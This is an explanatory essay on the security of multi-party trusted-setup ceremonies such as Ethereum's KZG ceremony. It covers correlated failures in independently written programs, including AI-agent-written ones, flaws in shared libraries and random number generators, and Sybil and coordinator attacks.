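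Writing many separate versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language. The 23 models included several each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the languages were Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the programs produced, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those passed all one million main tests. The other 21 failed at least once, the same number of programs as in 1986.

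Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio of 3.7 is lower than the 1986 ratio of ten, but one very poor program, which failed 10,469 tests, pulls it down. Chance overlaps between that program's failures and those of the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The 17 Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with only about five expected.

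Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 2.6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, though none of the programs admitted from OpenAI's agent failed a test. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

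Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle error seems to come more from difficulty than from ambiguity, and it resembles the students' incomplete geometry in 1986. But the models' overlapping training data could also explain the joint failures, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. It measures how much of the benefit expected from voting is achieved. For example, if a single program is fully correct 88% of the time and voting would raise this to 95% with independent failures, a vote that reaches 91% achieves three sevenths of the possible gain, or 0.43.

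| Programs voting | Share of expected gain, all combinations | Share of expected gain, all from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Using several models helped most. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt, including by asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. With five programs, the best-matched pair of models achieved 69% of the expected gain. But the most reliable pair, voting together, was fully correct 97% of the time, while one of the two models alone was fully correct 98% of the time.

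Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying problem. For one task, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs. Most of these patterns came from a single mistake, relying on overall quantities such as grid size when the answer depended on how the grid's cells were arranged.

The study's calculation of the expected gain assumes that all tests of a problem are equally difficult. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which would also appear with human programmers. The lower figures for a single model are harder to explain this way, because those programs were written for the same problems. The study left out the largest frontier models. Among the models it included, the stronger ones had failures that differed more from other models' failures, but programs written by the same strong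 model still tended to fail together.

### A majority or at least one

A set of programs can be inadequate for a voting system and still satisfy "at least one honest participant", because voting needs most of the programs to be right and the guarantee needs only one. Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a comparison of the two requirements for three programs drawn at random from their 27.

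| Failures per million tests | If independent | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One given program fails | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of the three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three fail | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

Because the programs' failures were correlated, the majority was wrong about 34 times as often as it would have been if they had failed independently. Voting was still 19 times as reliable as a single program on average, although Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. At least one of the three programs was right on all but about one test in a million. No more than eight programs failed on any one test, so any group of nine would have included at least one correct program on every test.

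In relative terms, though, correlation raised the failure rate of "at least one" more. All three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as independence would predict, while a majority was wrong 34 times as often. "At least one" still fails less often because its failure rate under independence would be far lower.

The AI-written programs show a similar contrast. Of all the possible groups of three from Ron and colleagues' 48 programs, 68% never produced a wrong majority, while 92% contained a program that had passed every test. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. It could not correct the circle error when two of the three programs had it, whereas "at least one" would have needed only one sound program.

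Eckhardt and Lee consider an input that 60% of programmers would handle incorrectly. Adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input, but makes it less likely that every program is wrong.

| Separately written programs | Majority wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 11 | 75% | 0.4% |
| 101 | 98% | practically 0% |

As the number of programs grows, the risk that the majority is wrong approaches the share of inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, plus half the share on which they split evenly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the risk is lowest with seven programs and rises as more are added. The risk that all programs fail can keep falling until only the inputs that every programmer gets wrong remain. If 60% of programmers forgot to wipe the secret properly, a ceremony with eleven separately written programs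 would still have a 99.6% chance of including at least one that wiped it properly. That program's user would also have to meet the other conditions for honesty.

These figures assume that inputs are random. An attacker who can choose the input will look for the worst one, so a given set of three programs gives no protection if all three fail on even one input. None of the million tests made nine or more of the 1986 programs fail together, so an attacker choosing among those inputs could not have made every program in a set that large fail.

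A component that every program uses defeats both requirements. In 1986 all the students had to use the same supplied function for comparing numbers, and an error in it could have made all 27 programs wrong together. The experiment counted a program as wrong only if it disagreed with the reference program, so a fault common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this but thought such a fault very unlikely. On an input that triggers a fault in a shared component, the difficulty is 100%. Adding another separately written program that uses the same component improves neither the vote nor the chance that at least one program is right.

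## Shared code, randomness and hardware in a ceremony

A contributor's secret depends on several layers of other people's work. A written protocol defines the computation. A client, the program the contributor runs, carries it out using an arithmetic library. The operating system or browser supplies random numbers, and a processor runs everything. The contribution protects the trapdoor only if all these layers are sound.

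Wang and colleagues call Ethereum's 2023 ceremony a model example of using several implementations. The ceremony's records show which layers the organisers varied and which many contributors still shared.

### The written protocol

Every correct client follows the same specification, so an error in it affects all contributors, even if they use different programs. The unneeded elements in Zcash's 2016 parameters were an error of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, the ceremony used a construction taken directly from a research paper, and the results were widely published before Ariel Gabizon found the mistake.

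A simplified version of the check shows why the extra elements were dangerous. The verifier adds a number computed from the public part of a statement to a number the prover supplies for the private part, and accepts if the total is right. Suppose the public number is 5, the prover supplies 12, and the right total is 17. A forger who wants to reuse the proof for a statement with a public number of 8 must supply 9 instead. To prevent this, the verifier also requires a copy of the prover's number multiplied by another secret. Provers don't know that secret, so they can only build the copy from pieces in the parameters that are already multiplied by it. Those pieces should have existed only for the private part, but Zcash's parameters also included them for the public part. A forger could therefore subtract 3 from the prover's number and make the matching change to the copy.

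More honest participants would not have helped, because the forger does not need the trapdoor. When Zcash's engineers learned of the flaw, they quietly withdrew the transcripts that contained the extra elements.

Before Ethereum's ceremony, the security firm SECBIT Labs spent almost four weeks reviewing the specification and a Rust program that implemented it. Its *KZG10 Ceremony Audit Report* (2022) describes no critical problems but lists typos in two of the specification's checks, which the organisers corrected. Programmers who work independently can still copy the same error from a shared specification.

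### The client and its download

Wang and colleagues found that many projects' documentation was too incomplete for an outsider to write a compatible program, so contributors had to download and run the reference code.

Ethereum developers considered this problem early. In the *Sharding multi-party computation ceremony* thread, one participant warned that a single client would be a single point of failure and asked for several implementations on several processor architectures. The organisers later offered grants of $500 to $10,000 for new clients. In its *KZG Ceremony Grant Round* (2022), the Ethereum Foundation asked for unusual languages and compilers, custom curve arithmetic and good random number generation. According to its *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline*, the aim was implementations with "non-correlated characteristics".

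The Ethereum Foundation's record of the ceremony lists seven command-line clients and three browser interfaces, two of which are versions of the same program. The developers of *CZG-Keremony* chose JavaScript because nobody had yet written a client purely in that language. Writing separate clients also helped developers find one another's mistakes. While working on *go-kzg-ceremony-client*, a Go client, Ignacio Hagopian found and fixed a small bug in one of the Rust clients. Hagopian also published test cases with fixed secrets so that other developers could check their results against those of the coordinator's software. These tests can reveal mistakes in the computation, but not whether a client chooses its own secrets well.

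The Foundation's record doesn't break down the 141,416 contributions by client, but it describes the hosted website as part of the regular way to generate randomness, so a large majority of contributions may have come through that one page. The total overstates the number of people, since many contributions came from linked accounts.

A website sends its program to each visitor anew, so anyone who broke into the server could have given all later visitors a version that leaked their secrets, even if the published source code was flawless. The Foundation offered some protection by also distributing copies through IPFS, a network in which a file's address is a hash of its contents. One copy was the exact version that auditors had examined, and contributors could be sure of getting it by using its hash. The latest copy had minor differences from the audited version.

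Command-line users faced a similar choice. The Ethereum Foundation's *Contributing to the KZG Ceremony using an air-gapped machine* explains how to build Hagopian's client from source, but calls downloading the finished program the easiest option. Its instructions don't include checking that the download matches the source. If someone had replaced the file, everyone who then downloaded it would have received the altered version.

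### The arithmetic library

The ten listed clients and interfaces perform their curve arithmetic with five libraries.

| Library | Command-line clients | Browser interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| blst | Chotto (Java), Towers of Pau (Go), cpp-kzg-ceremony-client (C++), kzg-ceremony-client (C#) | None |
| gnark-crypto | go-kzg-ceremony-client (Go) | Doge KZG |
| Arkworks | None | Main interface, two versions |
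| kilic | eth-KZG-ceremony-alt (Go) | None |
| noble-curves | czg-keremony (JavaScript) | None |

Four of the seven command-line clients relied on blst, although they were written in four different languages. The second browser interface, Doge KZG, took its code for gathering randomness from the main interface and its computation from Hagopian's client, according to its project page, *KZG Ceremony client with all the features you never wanted*. Someone who used Doge KZG to avoid the main website would still have relied on the same method of collecting randomness.

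Faults in how a library handles secrets are more dangerous than arithmetic errors, because the published parameters can still be valid. An arithmetic error would usually make them fail the public checks. A library might choose secrets badly, leave copies of them in memory or leak information about them through the time a calculation takes.

Auditors don't always examine the underlying libraries in depth. SECBIT Labs checked the libraries for known vulnerabilities but left the security of their algorithms and implementations out of scope. The Foundation's record links to audits of blst and gnark-crypto but not of the other three libraries in the table, including the one used by the main browser interface.

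An audit doesn't guarantee that a library is free of bugs either. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* (2025) describes a fault in a blst function that converts a batch of curve points to another format. One point at infinity, the curve's equivalent of zero, would turn every other point in the batch into zero. The auditors thought the fault unlikely to affect Ethereum's commitment libraries, because those that used this part of blst removed such points first. The auditors found it two years after the ceremony and didn't connect it with any contribution.

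Programmers can also misuse a sound library. Shortly before the ceremony, the security firm Sigma Prime reviewed the coordinator's software and the main browser interface. The one critical problem reported in its *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) was that the coordinator's code ignored error messages from blst. A contributor could have sent zero bytes in place of a valid point, and the code would have ignored the resulting error and continued with the point at infinity. The check for a secret of zero looked only for the standard encoding of that point, which starts with a different byte, so it would have let the contribution through. All current and later parameters would then have become zero, making the ceremony useless.

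Every contribution went through this software, so variety among the clients would not have helped. The developers fixed the fault. Hagopian's client also let anyone download the transcript and check it with a different library, so people depended less on the coordinator's own checks.

The coordinator's code could use blst or Arkworks. Sigma Prime found two unusual inputs that the libraries treated differently, but neither difference was dangerous because other checks would have rejected the inputs. The code also had a mode that combined both libraries, but it generated secrets with only one of them. Products can be cross-checked because two correct libraries should give the same result for the same inputs. There is no simple way to do this for random numbers, since two good generators should give different ones.

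The auditors also listed reminders the programmers had left in the code, including one to wipe the secret from memory where possible. Sigma Prime considered this a low threat, and the developers dealt with the reminders before the final report.

### The random number generator

Programs usually produce secrets by stretching a short, unpredictable seed into as many random-looking bytes as they need. The same seed always gives the same secret. If the seed has only a few possible values, so does the secret, and checking the transcript won't reveal the problem.

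Sigma Prime found a mild fault at this layer in random_fr(), a function that generated secrets in the code built on blst. It stretched a 32-byte seed into 64 bytes to prevent bias, but then used only 32 of them. A secret has to be smaller than the number of elements in the curve group, so the program divides a random number by the group size and keeps the remainder. A 32-byte number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 2.2 times the group size. About a fifth of the possible secrets each result from three of these values and the rest from two, which makes the first group one and a half times as likely to be chosen. Using all 64 bytes would have made the difference far too small to matter.

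Even the biased version left far too many possible secrets for anyone to search, and Sigma Prime rated the severity as low. The developers switched to blst's own key generator, as recommended, and changed the Arkworks code to match. If the function had used only 4 bytes, every user of that code would have drawn from the same 4.3 billion secrets, and the mistake would have been just as hard to see from outside.

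The Linux distribution Debian had a much worse flaw from 2006 to 2008. A maintainer removed two lines from its version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, because debugging tools had warned that they read uninitialised memory. One of those lines also fed all the collected randomness into the random number generator. Without it, only the process number still varied. The operating system gave one to each running program, and by default it had at most 32,768 possible values. For any given type of machine and key, an attacker could list every key the generator could produce.

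Debian announced the flaw in May 2008, about 20 months after introducing it. It affected keys for remote logins, private networks and secure websites, on Debian and on distributions derived from it, such as Ubuntu. Programs by unrelated authors were vulnerable because they all called the same library.

### Why weak secrets do not protect each other

Suppose that 1,000 people contribute from machines with a flaw like Debian's, so that each secret comes from one of 32,768 seeds. The trapdoor is the product of all the secrets. If an attacker can test each secret separately, they have to try at most 1,000 × 32,768 seeds, or about 33 million, instead of 32,768¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

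For example, the three participants in the first section's toy ceremony used the secrets 3, 7 and 4, and the first published number went from 2 to 8, then 12, then 13. Suppose an attacker knows that the third participant's generator can produce only 4 or 5. Modulo 23, 12⁴ is 13 and 12⁵ is 18. The participant published 13, so the secret was 4. If the other two generators also had only two possible outputs each, the attacker could find all three secrets with at most six trials. With 1,000 such participants, 2,000 trials would be enough, even though there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of secrets.

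Ethereum's transcript allows the same kind of test. The specification, as SECBIT Labs quote it, requires each contributor to multiply a fixed public point, g2, by their secret and add the result to a public list. *Implementing the powers of tau contributor*, by arnaucube, who wrote one of the clients, explains that verifiers use this result to confirm that the new parameters equal the old ones multiplied by the contributor's secret. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to a strong secret, but anyone with a short list of candidates can multiply g2 by each one and see which matches.

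Ethereum's *kzg-ceremony-specs* call for four separate sets of parameters, so each contributor publishes four such values. The following figures are for one set.

| What the attacker searches | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| One weak contribution | 32,768 |
| 1,000 weak contributions, one at a time | 32,768,000 |
| 1,000 weak contributions from the same client, using a shared table | 32,768 |
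| All combinations of 1,000 weak secrets | 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

The table works because every contributor multiplies the same point, g2, and if they all use the same client, their candidate secrets are also the same. The attacker can multiply g2 by all 32,768 candidates once and look up each contributor's published value. At 1,000 multiplications a second, building the table would take about half a minute, while the 33 million separate trials would take about nine hours.

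If the attacker could see only the final parameters, enough weak secrets would be secure in combination. Seventeen secrets with 32,768 possibilities each have 2²⁵⁵ combinations, about as many as there are possible trapdoors. But outsiders couldn't check the individual contributions if a ceremony published only the final parameters. Deleting the intermediate values afterwards, as some projects did, doesn't solve the problem, because the coordinator has already seen them and may have kept a copy.

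The attack works only if every secret is weak. If one of the 1,000 contributors generates their secret by rolling dice, the attacker can find the other 999 secrets and still not know the trapdoor.

### Operating systems, browsers and processors

Clients with different authors and libraries often get their seeds from the same source, the operating system. Hagopian's client uses the generator in Go's standard library, which relies on the operating system. A web page uses the browser's generator, which normally does too. A flaw in the operating system can therefore affect users of all ten clients. The operating system may also copy a running program's memory to disk, so a secret can survive even if the client wipes its own copy.

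Some careful contributors started their computers from a fresh operating system on a USB stick, which protected them from any spyware on their usual systems. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (2023) describes one group that used Tails, a privacy-focused system, and another that used Ubuntu. But Tails and Ubuntu both descend from Debian, so a flaw introduced in Debian could reach both groups, as the 2008 flaw reached Ubuntu.

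Operating systems get some of their randomness from the processor. In October 2025, an engineer at Meta reported that RDSEED, an instruction that programs use to request random bits, could fail on AMD's Zen 5 chips and still signal success. Under a heavy memory load, more than 10% of the results marked successful were zero. AMD confirmed that the fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

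This flaw left every value possible but made zero far too common, whereas Debian's reduced the output to a short list. If a program built a 256-bit secret from eight 32-bit results, each with an independent 10% chance of being zero, all eight would be zero about once in 100 million times, and 43% of secrets would contain no false zeros. A typical secret would still be strong. The risk would be greater if the failures came in bursts, since one secret could then consist mostly of zeros. Linux and other systems mix the processor's output with other sources, so the flaw mainly threatened programs that used the instruction on its own.

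Different brand names can also hide a shared chip. In 2017, Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys in a predictable form. RSA keys depend on two secret prime numbers, and the library's shortcut for finding them left a recognisable structure in the primes. The chips were in smart cards, security keys and laptops from many suppliers, and in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The library had passed official security certification.

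For the smallest keys the researchers studied, 512 bits long, each prime came from a pool of about 2⁹⁹ candidates instead of nearly 2²⁵⁰. That is far too many to try one by one, but the structure of the primes allowed a much faster attack. It took at most about 97 days on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 years for a 2,048-bit key, and an attacker could divide the work among many cores. The number of candidates is therefore only an upper limit on the work an attack requires. Ceremonies like Ethereum's don't use RSA keys, so this flaw would not have exposed their secrets. But contributors who bought different brands of device could share a faulty chip in the same way.

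Some organisers have tried to protect the hardware by buying each computer from a randomly chosen shop and using it only for the ceremony. Wang and colleagues recommend machines that have never been connected to a network. These measures make it hard to tamper with a particular contributor's computer, but they don't help against a design flaw, which is present in every copy of a chip.

### Fourteen unusual contributions

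Ethereum's organisers set aside the first half of April 2023 for contributors who wanted to generate their randomness in unusual ways. The Ethereum Foundation lists 14 such contributions. One team computed its contribution on a satellite, and another detonated four pounds of explosive and recorded the tremors. Forty people in New York made a music album in a day while four offline laptops picked up the sound. Other contributors used lightning, a marble run with 23 sensors, and cats playing with a ball containing motion sensors.

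The Foundation mainly wanted some contributions that would survive a failure of the regular website. It also wanted different hardware and software, isolated machines, and detailed public records that a malicious organiser would find hard to fake.

The sources of randomness varied more than the programs. In *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions*, the organisers Beekhuizen and Van Epps (2023) recommended two clients that could work offline, and the Foundation's instructions for isolated machines were written for one of them, Hagopian's. The satellite and marble-run teams both used it, and *go-kzg-ceremony-client* also lists the cat project and a contributor with a dice tower as users. At least four of the 14 therefore ran the same program with the same arithmetic library. If that program had ignored the randomness its users supplied, none of these sources would have helped.

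Two of the special contributions did use new software. One used the JavaScript client, and the other used an iPhone client whose author had also written a new arithmetic library for it. At least three contributors used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so there was some overlap in hardware too.

The grant programme asked contributors to destroy their randomness and to document the process, for example with a video. Several contributors destroyed the memory cards or drives that had held their data. But if someone could reconstruct the dice rolls or sensor readings from a video, they might recover the secret. A source of randomness has to be secret as well as unpredictable, because if a contributor uses a public event, an attacker can try to record it too.

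### Mixing several sources

Contributors can avoid depending on one generator by mixing several sources of randomness into a single secret. As in the ceremony itself, one good source is enough, even if the others are bad. Clients usually combine their sources with a hash function. The main browser interface mixed mouse movements and keystrokes with 32 bytes from the browser's generator. Sigma Prime called an early version of that code inefficient but found that it lost no randomness.

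Weak sources of randomness can reinforce each other inside one contribution, because an attacker sees only the mixed result. Two independent seeds with 32,768 possibilities each give about 1.07 billion combinations. If the seeds were used in two separate contributions, the attacker could search for each one separately and would need at most 65,536 trials in total. An ordinary die is a much better source. A hundred fair rolls have about 2²⁵⁸ possible outcomes, more than the number of possible secrets, so the secret is unpredictable even if the computer's generator is weak. Numbers that people make up, or get from a language model, are much less random than their length suggests.

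Public sources of randomness add unpredictability but little or no secrecy. Hagopian's client could mix in the latest value from drand, a network that publishes random numbers at regular intervals, or the contents of any web address. In one example, it downloads 52,919 bytes from a website. Anyone can download the same page or read drand's past values. If the system's own generator has failed, an attacker who knows roughly when the contribution took place has only a few drand values to try.

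The sources must also be independent. If a client multiplies its sources together, a malicious device that supplies the last number and can read the others could cancel them out and choose the result. Hashing the sources together instead makes this harder, because the device can then only try different numbers until it finds a result it can use.

Mixing also depends on the code that does it. A client might append the dice rolls to the system's random bytes and then pass only the first 32 bytes to the next step. The dice would have no effect, and the contributor would see nothing unusual. The fault in random_fr() was a similar truncation, but the bytes it discarded came from the same seed as the ones it kept.

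A malicious client could ignore all the sources of randomness and compute the secret from the current parameters and a key known to the client's author. The result would look random to everyone else, but the author could repeat the calculation using the parameters in the transcript. The attack would therefore work even on a computer that has never been connected to a network.

A contributor could detect this by making the secret entirely from dice rolls and entering the same rolls into two unrelated clients. Both should produce the same public value, provided they turn rolls into a secret in the same way and add no randomness of their own. The contributor then loses the protection of mixing the rolls with a client's randomness, and exposes the secret to two programs that could leak it instead of one.

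## One controller behind many identities

Even perfect software and hardware cannot protect a ceremony if one person made every contribution and kept the secrets. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, which spread data or work across many strangers' computers to limit the harm from a few malicious participants. Douceur distinguishes entities, the parties that actually exist, from identities, the labels under which others know them. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities. If a network copies a file to five identities for safety, one entity may hold all five copies.

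### What Douceur proved

Douceur concludes that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a stranger on a network can nearly always present more than one. He makes generous assumptions about the network, such as that every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. In a direct test, two identities show that they are distinct by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

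- A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one ordinary computer can pass as any number of participants, because it is free again after each test.
- If ten accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, ten dishonest parties can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like.
- If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, even the weakest attacker can gain 100 identities, by passing the tests of a different group of ten each time.

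Participants could prevent one party from posing as many only if they had nearly equal resources, all tested every identity at the same moment, and required more vouchers for each identity than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

They are especially unrealistic for a ceremony, because participants take turns. Ethereum's ceremony accepted 141,416 contributions in 208 days, about one every two minutes. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2022), contributing took less than a minute. One computer could therefore have made all the contributions, one after another. Testing everyone at once would require everyone to be online together, which had kept the earliest ceremonies small.

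Some networks identify computers by their internet addresses or by keys built into their hardware. The authority in Douceur's result can be whoever issues these. Douceur warns that designers may not notice that they depend on this authority, and that an unrelated change to the addressing system can then remove their protection against duplicate identities.

### False names and collusion

A bidder in an auction can profit from using extra names even if everyone else is honest. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analyses auctions of several items in which people can bid on any combination. In one standard design, the items go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others receive.

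Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7 and both at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under a single name, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If the bidder instead uses two names and bids 7 for a different item under each, both names win. If either name withdrew, the rival would win the pair, worth 12. With both names present, the other name wins an item worth 7, so each name pays the difference of 5, and the bidder gets the same two items for 10. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this type can always give the items to those who value them most and also make truthful bidding under one name every bidder's best strategy.

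A false-name bidder profits because, under the auction's rules, the number of names affects the outcome. But a ceremony's parameters are equally strong whether one controller uses one name or a thousand. The extra names mislead people who count them and take up turns that others could have used.

Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion, but a rule that prevents either one can still allow the other. For example, a seller might set a fixed price and choose the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. Separate bidders gain nothing by coordinating, but a bidder with ten names has ten chances of winning. In another of their examples, a bidder gains nothing by using a false name, but two real bidders can cut their payments from 8 each to zero if each pretends to want only one item.

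The distinction matters in a ceremony because colluders can change their minds separately. Suppose ten people agree to pool their secrets, but each independently has a 10% chance of deleting theirs first. All ten secrets survive with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one person holds all ten secrets and has the same 10% chance of deleting them, the probability is 90%. Organisers can discourage collusion by recruiting people who distrust one another, but only if the participants really are separate people.

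### Why a transcript cannot reveal a Sybil

The contributions in a transcript don't show how many people made them. If everyone draws their secrets properly, contributions from N strangers who each make one look the same as those from a single controller who makes all N.

1. Each stranger draws a secret uniformly at random, regardless of what the others draw. The controller draws N secrets in the same way, so every possible list of N secrets is equally likely in both cases.
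2. A contribution and its validity proof result from a public procedure. Its inputs are the previous parameters, the new secret and some fresh random numbers for the proof. The controller follows the same procedure as the strangers.
3. Every possible set of contributions and proofs therefore has the same probability in both cases.
4. A test is a rule that turns such a set into a verdict. Since the sets are equally probable in both cases, so are the verdicts.

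A test that flagged 90% of ceremonies run by a single controller would therefore also flag 90% of genuine ones. Someone who put the chance of a single controller at 5% before studying the contributions should still put it at 5% afterward.

In the toy ceremony from the first section, there are three secrets between 1 and 10. The list 3, 7, 4 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up, whether three people each roll a ten-sided die once or one person rolls it three times. The same list also produces the same published numbers in both cases. The example is small enough that a reader can work out all three secrets, but they still can't tell how many people rolled the die. Better codebreaking would not reveal the number of people behind a real transcript either.

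A controller who carelessly reused a secret might be caught. In Ethereum's ceremony, two contributions with the same secret would have included the same published point, and a reader could have searched for repeats. But two strangers with the same broken random number generator could also produce a repeat, and a controller can easily avoid repeats. For example, the controller could derive all N secrets from a single password by hashing it with each number from 1 to N. Nobody could feasibly distinguish the results from independent draws, and the controller could reconstruct the trapdoor at any time from the password alone.

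The same reasoning applies to strangers who generate their secrets properly and share them afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that a ceremony's logs can show the public that the computations followed the protocol, but not that the participants did not collude.

Evidence about who controls an identity has to come from outside the contributions, for example from the names attached to them, the accounts behind those names, or people who were present.

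### Who could sign in to Ethereum's ceremony

Ethereum's organisers planned for Sybils from the start. PSE's design note *Contributor Identification* gives their most important aim as preventing a single actor from controlling the contributions. They also wanted to avoid turning anyone away, but recognised that any rule that keeps out Sybils will exclude some genuine people. They settled for a rule that would admit many unique contributors and perhaps a few Sybils.

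The organisers' *KZG Ceremony FAQs* also justify identity checks on the grounds that one person could otherwise submit so many contributions that others would not get a turn. The software chose the next contributor at random from an online lobby, so someone holding 900 of 1,000 places there would have received about nine turns out of ten.

Contributors had to sign in with an Ethereum address or an account on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Of the 141,416 contributions, 132,021 came through Ethereum addresses and 9,395 through GitHub. An Ethereum address qualified only if it had sent a minimum number of transactions before the ceremony began on 13 January 2023, so nobody could qualify with an address created after that. The Ethereum Foundation changed the minimum several times.

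| Period in 2023 | Earlier transactions required |
|---|---|
| 13 January to 13 March | 3 |
| 13 March to 16 April | No new public sign-ins |
| 16 to 25 April | 128 |
| 25 April to 8 May | 64 |
| 8 to 25 May | 32 |
| 25 May to 27 June | 16 |
| 27 June to 8 August | 8 |

Each transaction costs a fee, so the rule, like Douceur's resource tests, made extra identities more expensive without limiting each person to one. Someone who already owned 100 addresses with ten past transactions each could have used all of them in the first two months or in the last six weeks. Between mid-April and late June, the rule would have excluded all 100, along with every newcomer who had made only a few transactions.

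The organisers also blocked accounts that signed in or contacted the server too often. This blocked some honest contributors, so the organisers cleared the blocklist four times to let them back in.

After the ceremony, the Foundation reported that many contributions had clearly come from linked addresses controlled by single entities. It called the sign-in rules "minor impediments" to people who wanted to contribute repeatedly. It also advised against treating the contributors as a list of unique people, for example when giving away free tokens. PSE nevertheless referred to 140,000 participants in its retrospective.

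The Foundation found the links by analysing the transcript and blockchain activity together. This is consistent with the proof above, because the transcript also lists addresses, and every address has a public history. For instance, if one account had funded hundreds of others shortly before they all contributed, an analyst would suspect a common owner. But two addresses with no visible link may still belong to the same person, so counting unlinked addresses does not give the number of people either.

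### Whether the linked addresses did any harm

The Foundation responded to its own finding by saying that the linked contributions "were still adding entropy" and so did not weaken the result. Entropy here means unpredictability, which depends on who is trying to predict. If one person chose the secrets 3, 7 and 4 in the toy ceremony, each secret made the trapdoor harder to guess for outsiders but not for that person, who can multiply the three numbers to get the trapdoor, 7.

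The Foundation is right if at least one honest contributor was outside every group of linked addresses. The duplicates then did no damage, because an extra contribution cannot undo an honest one. The Foundation is also right if one of the groups had an honest controller. Someone who used 500 addresses to collect souvenirs, but ran sound software and did not keep the secret values, protected the trapdoor as well as any other honest participant.

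The number 141,416 is not evidence that either condition was met, because a single controller with enough addresses could have produced the same total. In its design note, PSE expected collusion and interference to become less likely as the number of contributors grew. That is reasonable if the contributors are different people, but the chance that every contribution fails depends on the number of independent controllers. If each controller has the 20% chance of failure used in the earlier examples, ten contributions from two independent controllers all fail one time in 25. With ten independent controllers, they all fail about one time in ten million.

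The sign-in rule provides some evidence that no single outsider controlled all the Ethereum addresses. That outsider would have needed at least 396,000 transactions made before the ceremony, three for each of the 132,021 contributions. They would also have had to keep every honest person out for 208 days while the organisers publicly invited everyone to join.

The 14 special contributions are stronger evidence because they came from named people and teams whose public records would have been hard to fake. As the Foundation pointed out, this is especially true of contributions by large groups. Someone who knows and trusts one of these teams has a better reason to believe in the ceremony than the other 141,402 entries provide. A reader who knows none of them still has to judge how likely it is that all 14 were dishonest or careless.

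### A dishonest coordinator

Most attackers would struggle to keep out every honest stranger, but a coordinator can refuse them. In PSE's design note, the coordinator decides who is eligible, even when contributors use their own software. Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 40 ceremonies and found that none was fully decentralised. They warn that a coordinator could censor particular contributors.

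In the worst case, a coordinator invents every participant. The coordinator draws all the secrets, computes the contributions in order, attaches valid proofs and publishes the result under made-up names. All the mathematical checks succeed, but the coordinator knows the trapdoor. A public beacon at the end doesn't help, since it adds no secrecy.

According to the Foundation's announcement, an attack would require either collaboration among all participants or a bug in every implementation. But a coordinator who invented all the participants could carry out the attack alone, without such a bug.

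A more careful coordinator might let people queue but give turns only to accomplices, and blame the delay on heavy traffic. The coordinator could also accept honest contributions and then publish a transcript that omits them. Contributors could discover the omission, so the coordinator might show each of them a separate transcript that includes their contribution, while the application uses parameters from yet another transcript.

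| Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Recompute the validity proofs | Invalid updates and discarded contributions |
| Compare the transcript's hash with other people's copies, and its last entry with the parameters in use | Separate transcripts for different audiences |
| Look up the history of each listed Ethereum address | Addresses that did not meet the sign-in rule |
| Ask the people named whether they took part | Entries that use real people's names without their knowledge |
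| Look for one's own contribution | A coordinator who left it out |

Anyone can run the first three checks, and Ethereum's organisers made them easier by publishing the full transcript and its hash. They also put part of the hash in the design of a commemorative token, which contributors have claimed more than 76,000 times. None of the three checks would expose a coordinator who had invented all the participants, if the coordinator owned enough old addresses.

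The *KZG Ceremony FAQs* therefore also recommend confirming that "either you or enough people you trust" appear in the transcript. Contributors who find their own entry and trust their own machine need no further check, even if the coordinator made the other 141,415 contributions. Everyone else can look for someone they trust and ask that person whether they contributed. A name alone is weak evidence, because a coordinator can type in any name.

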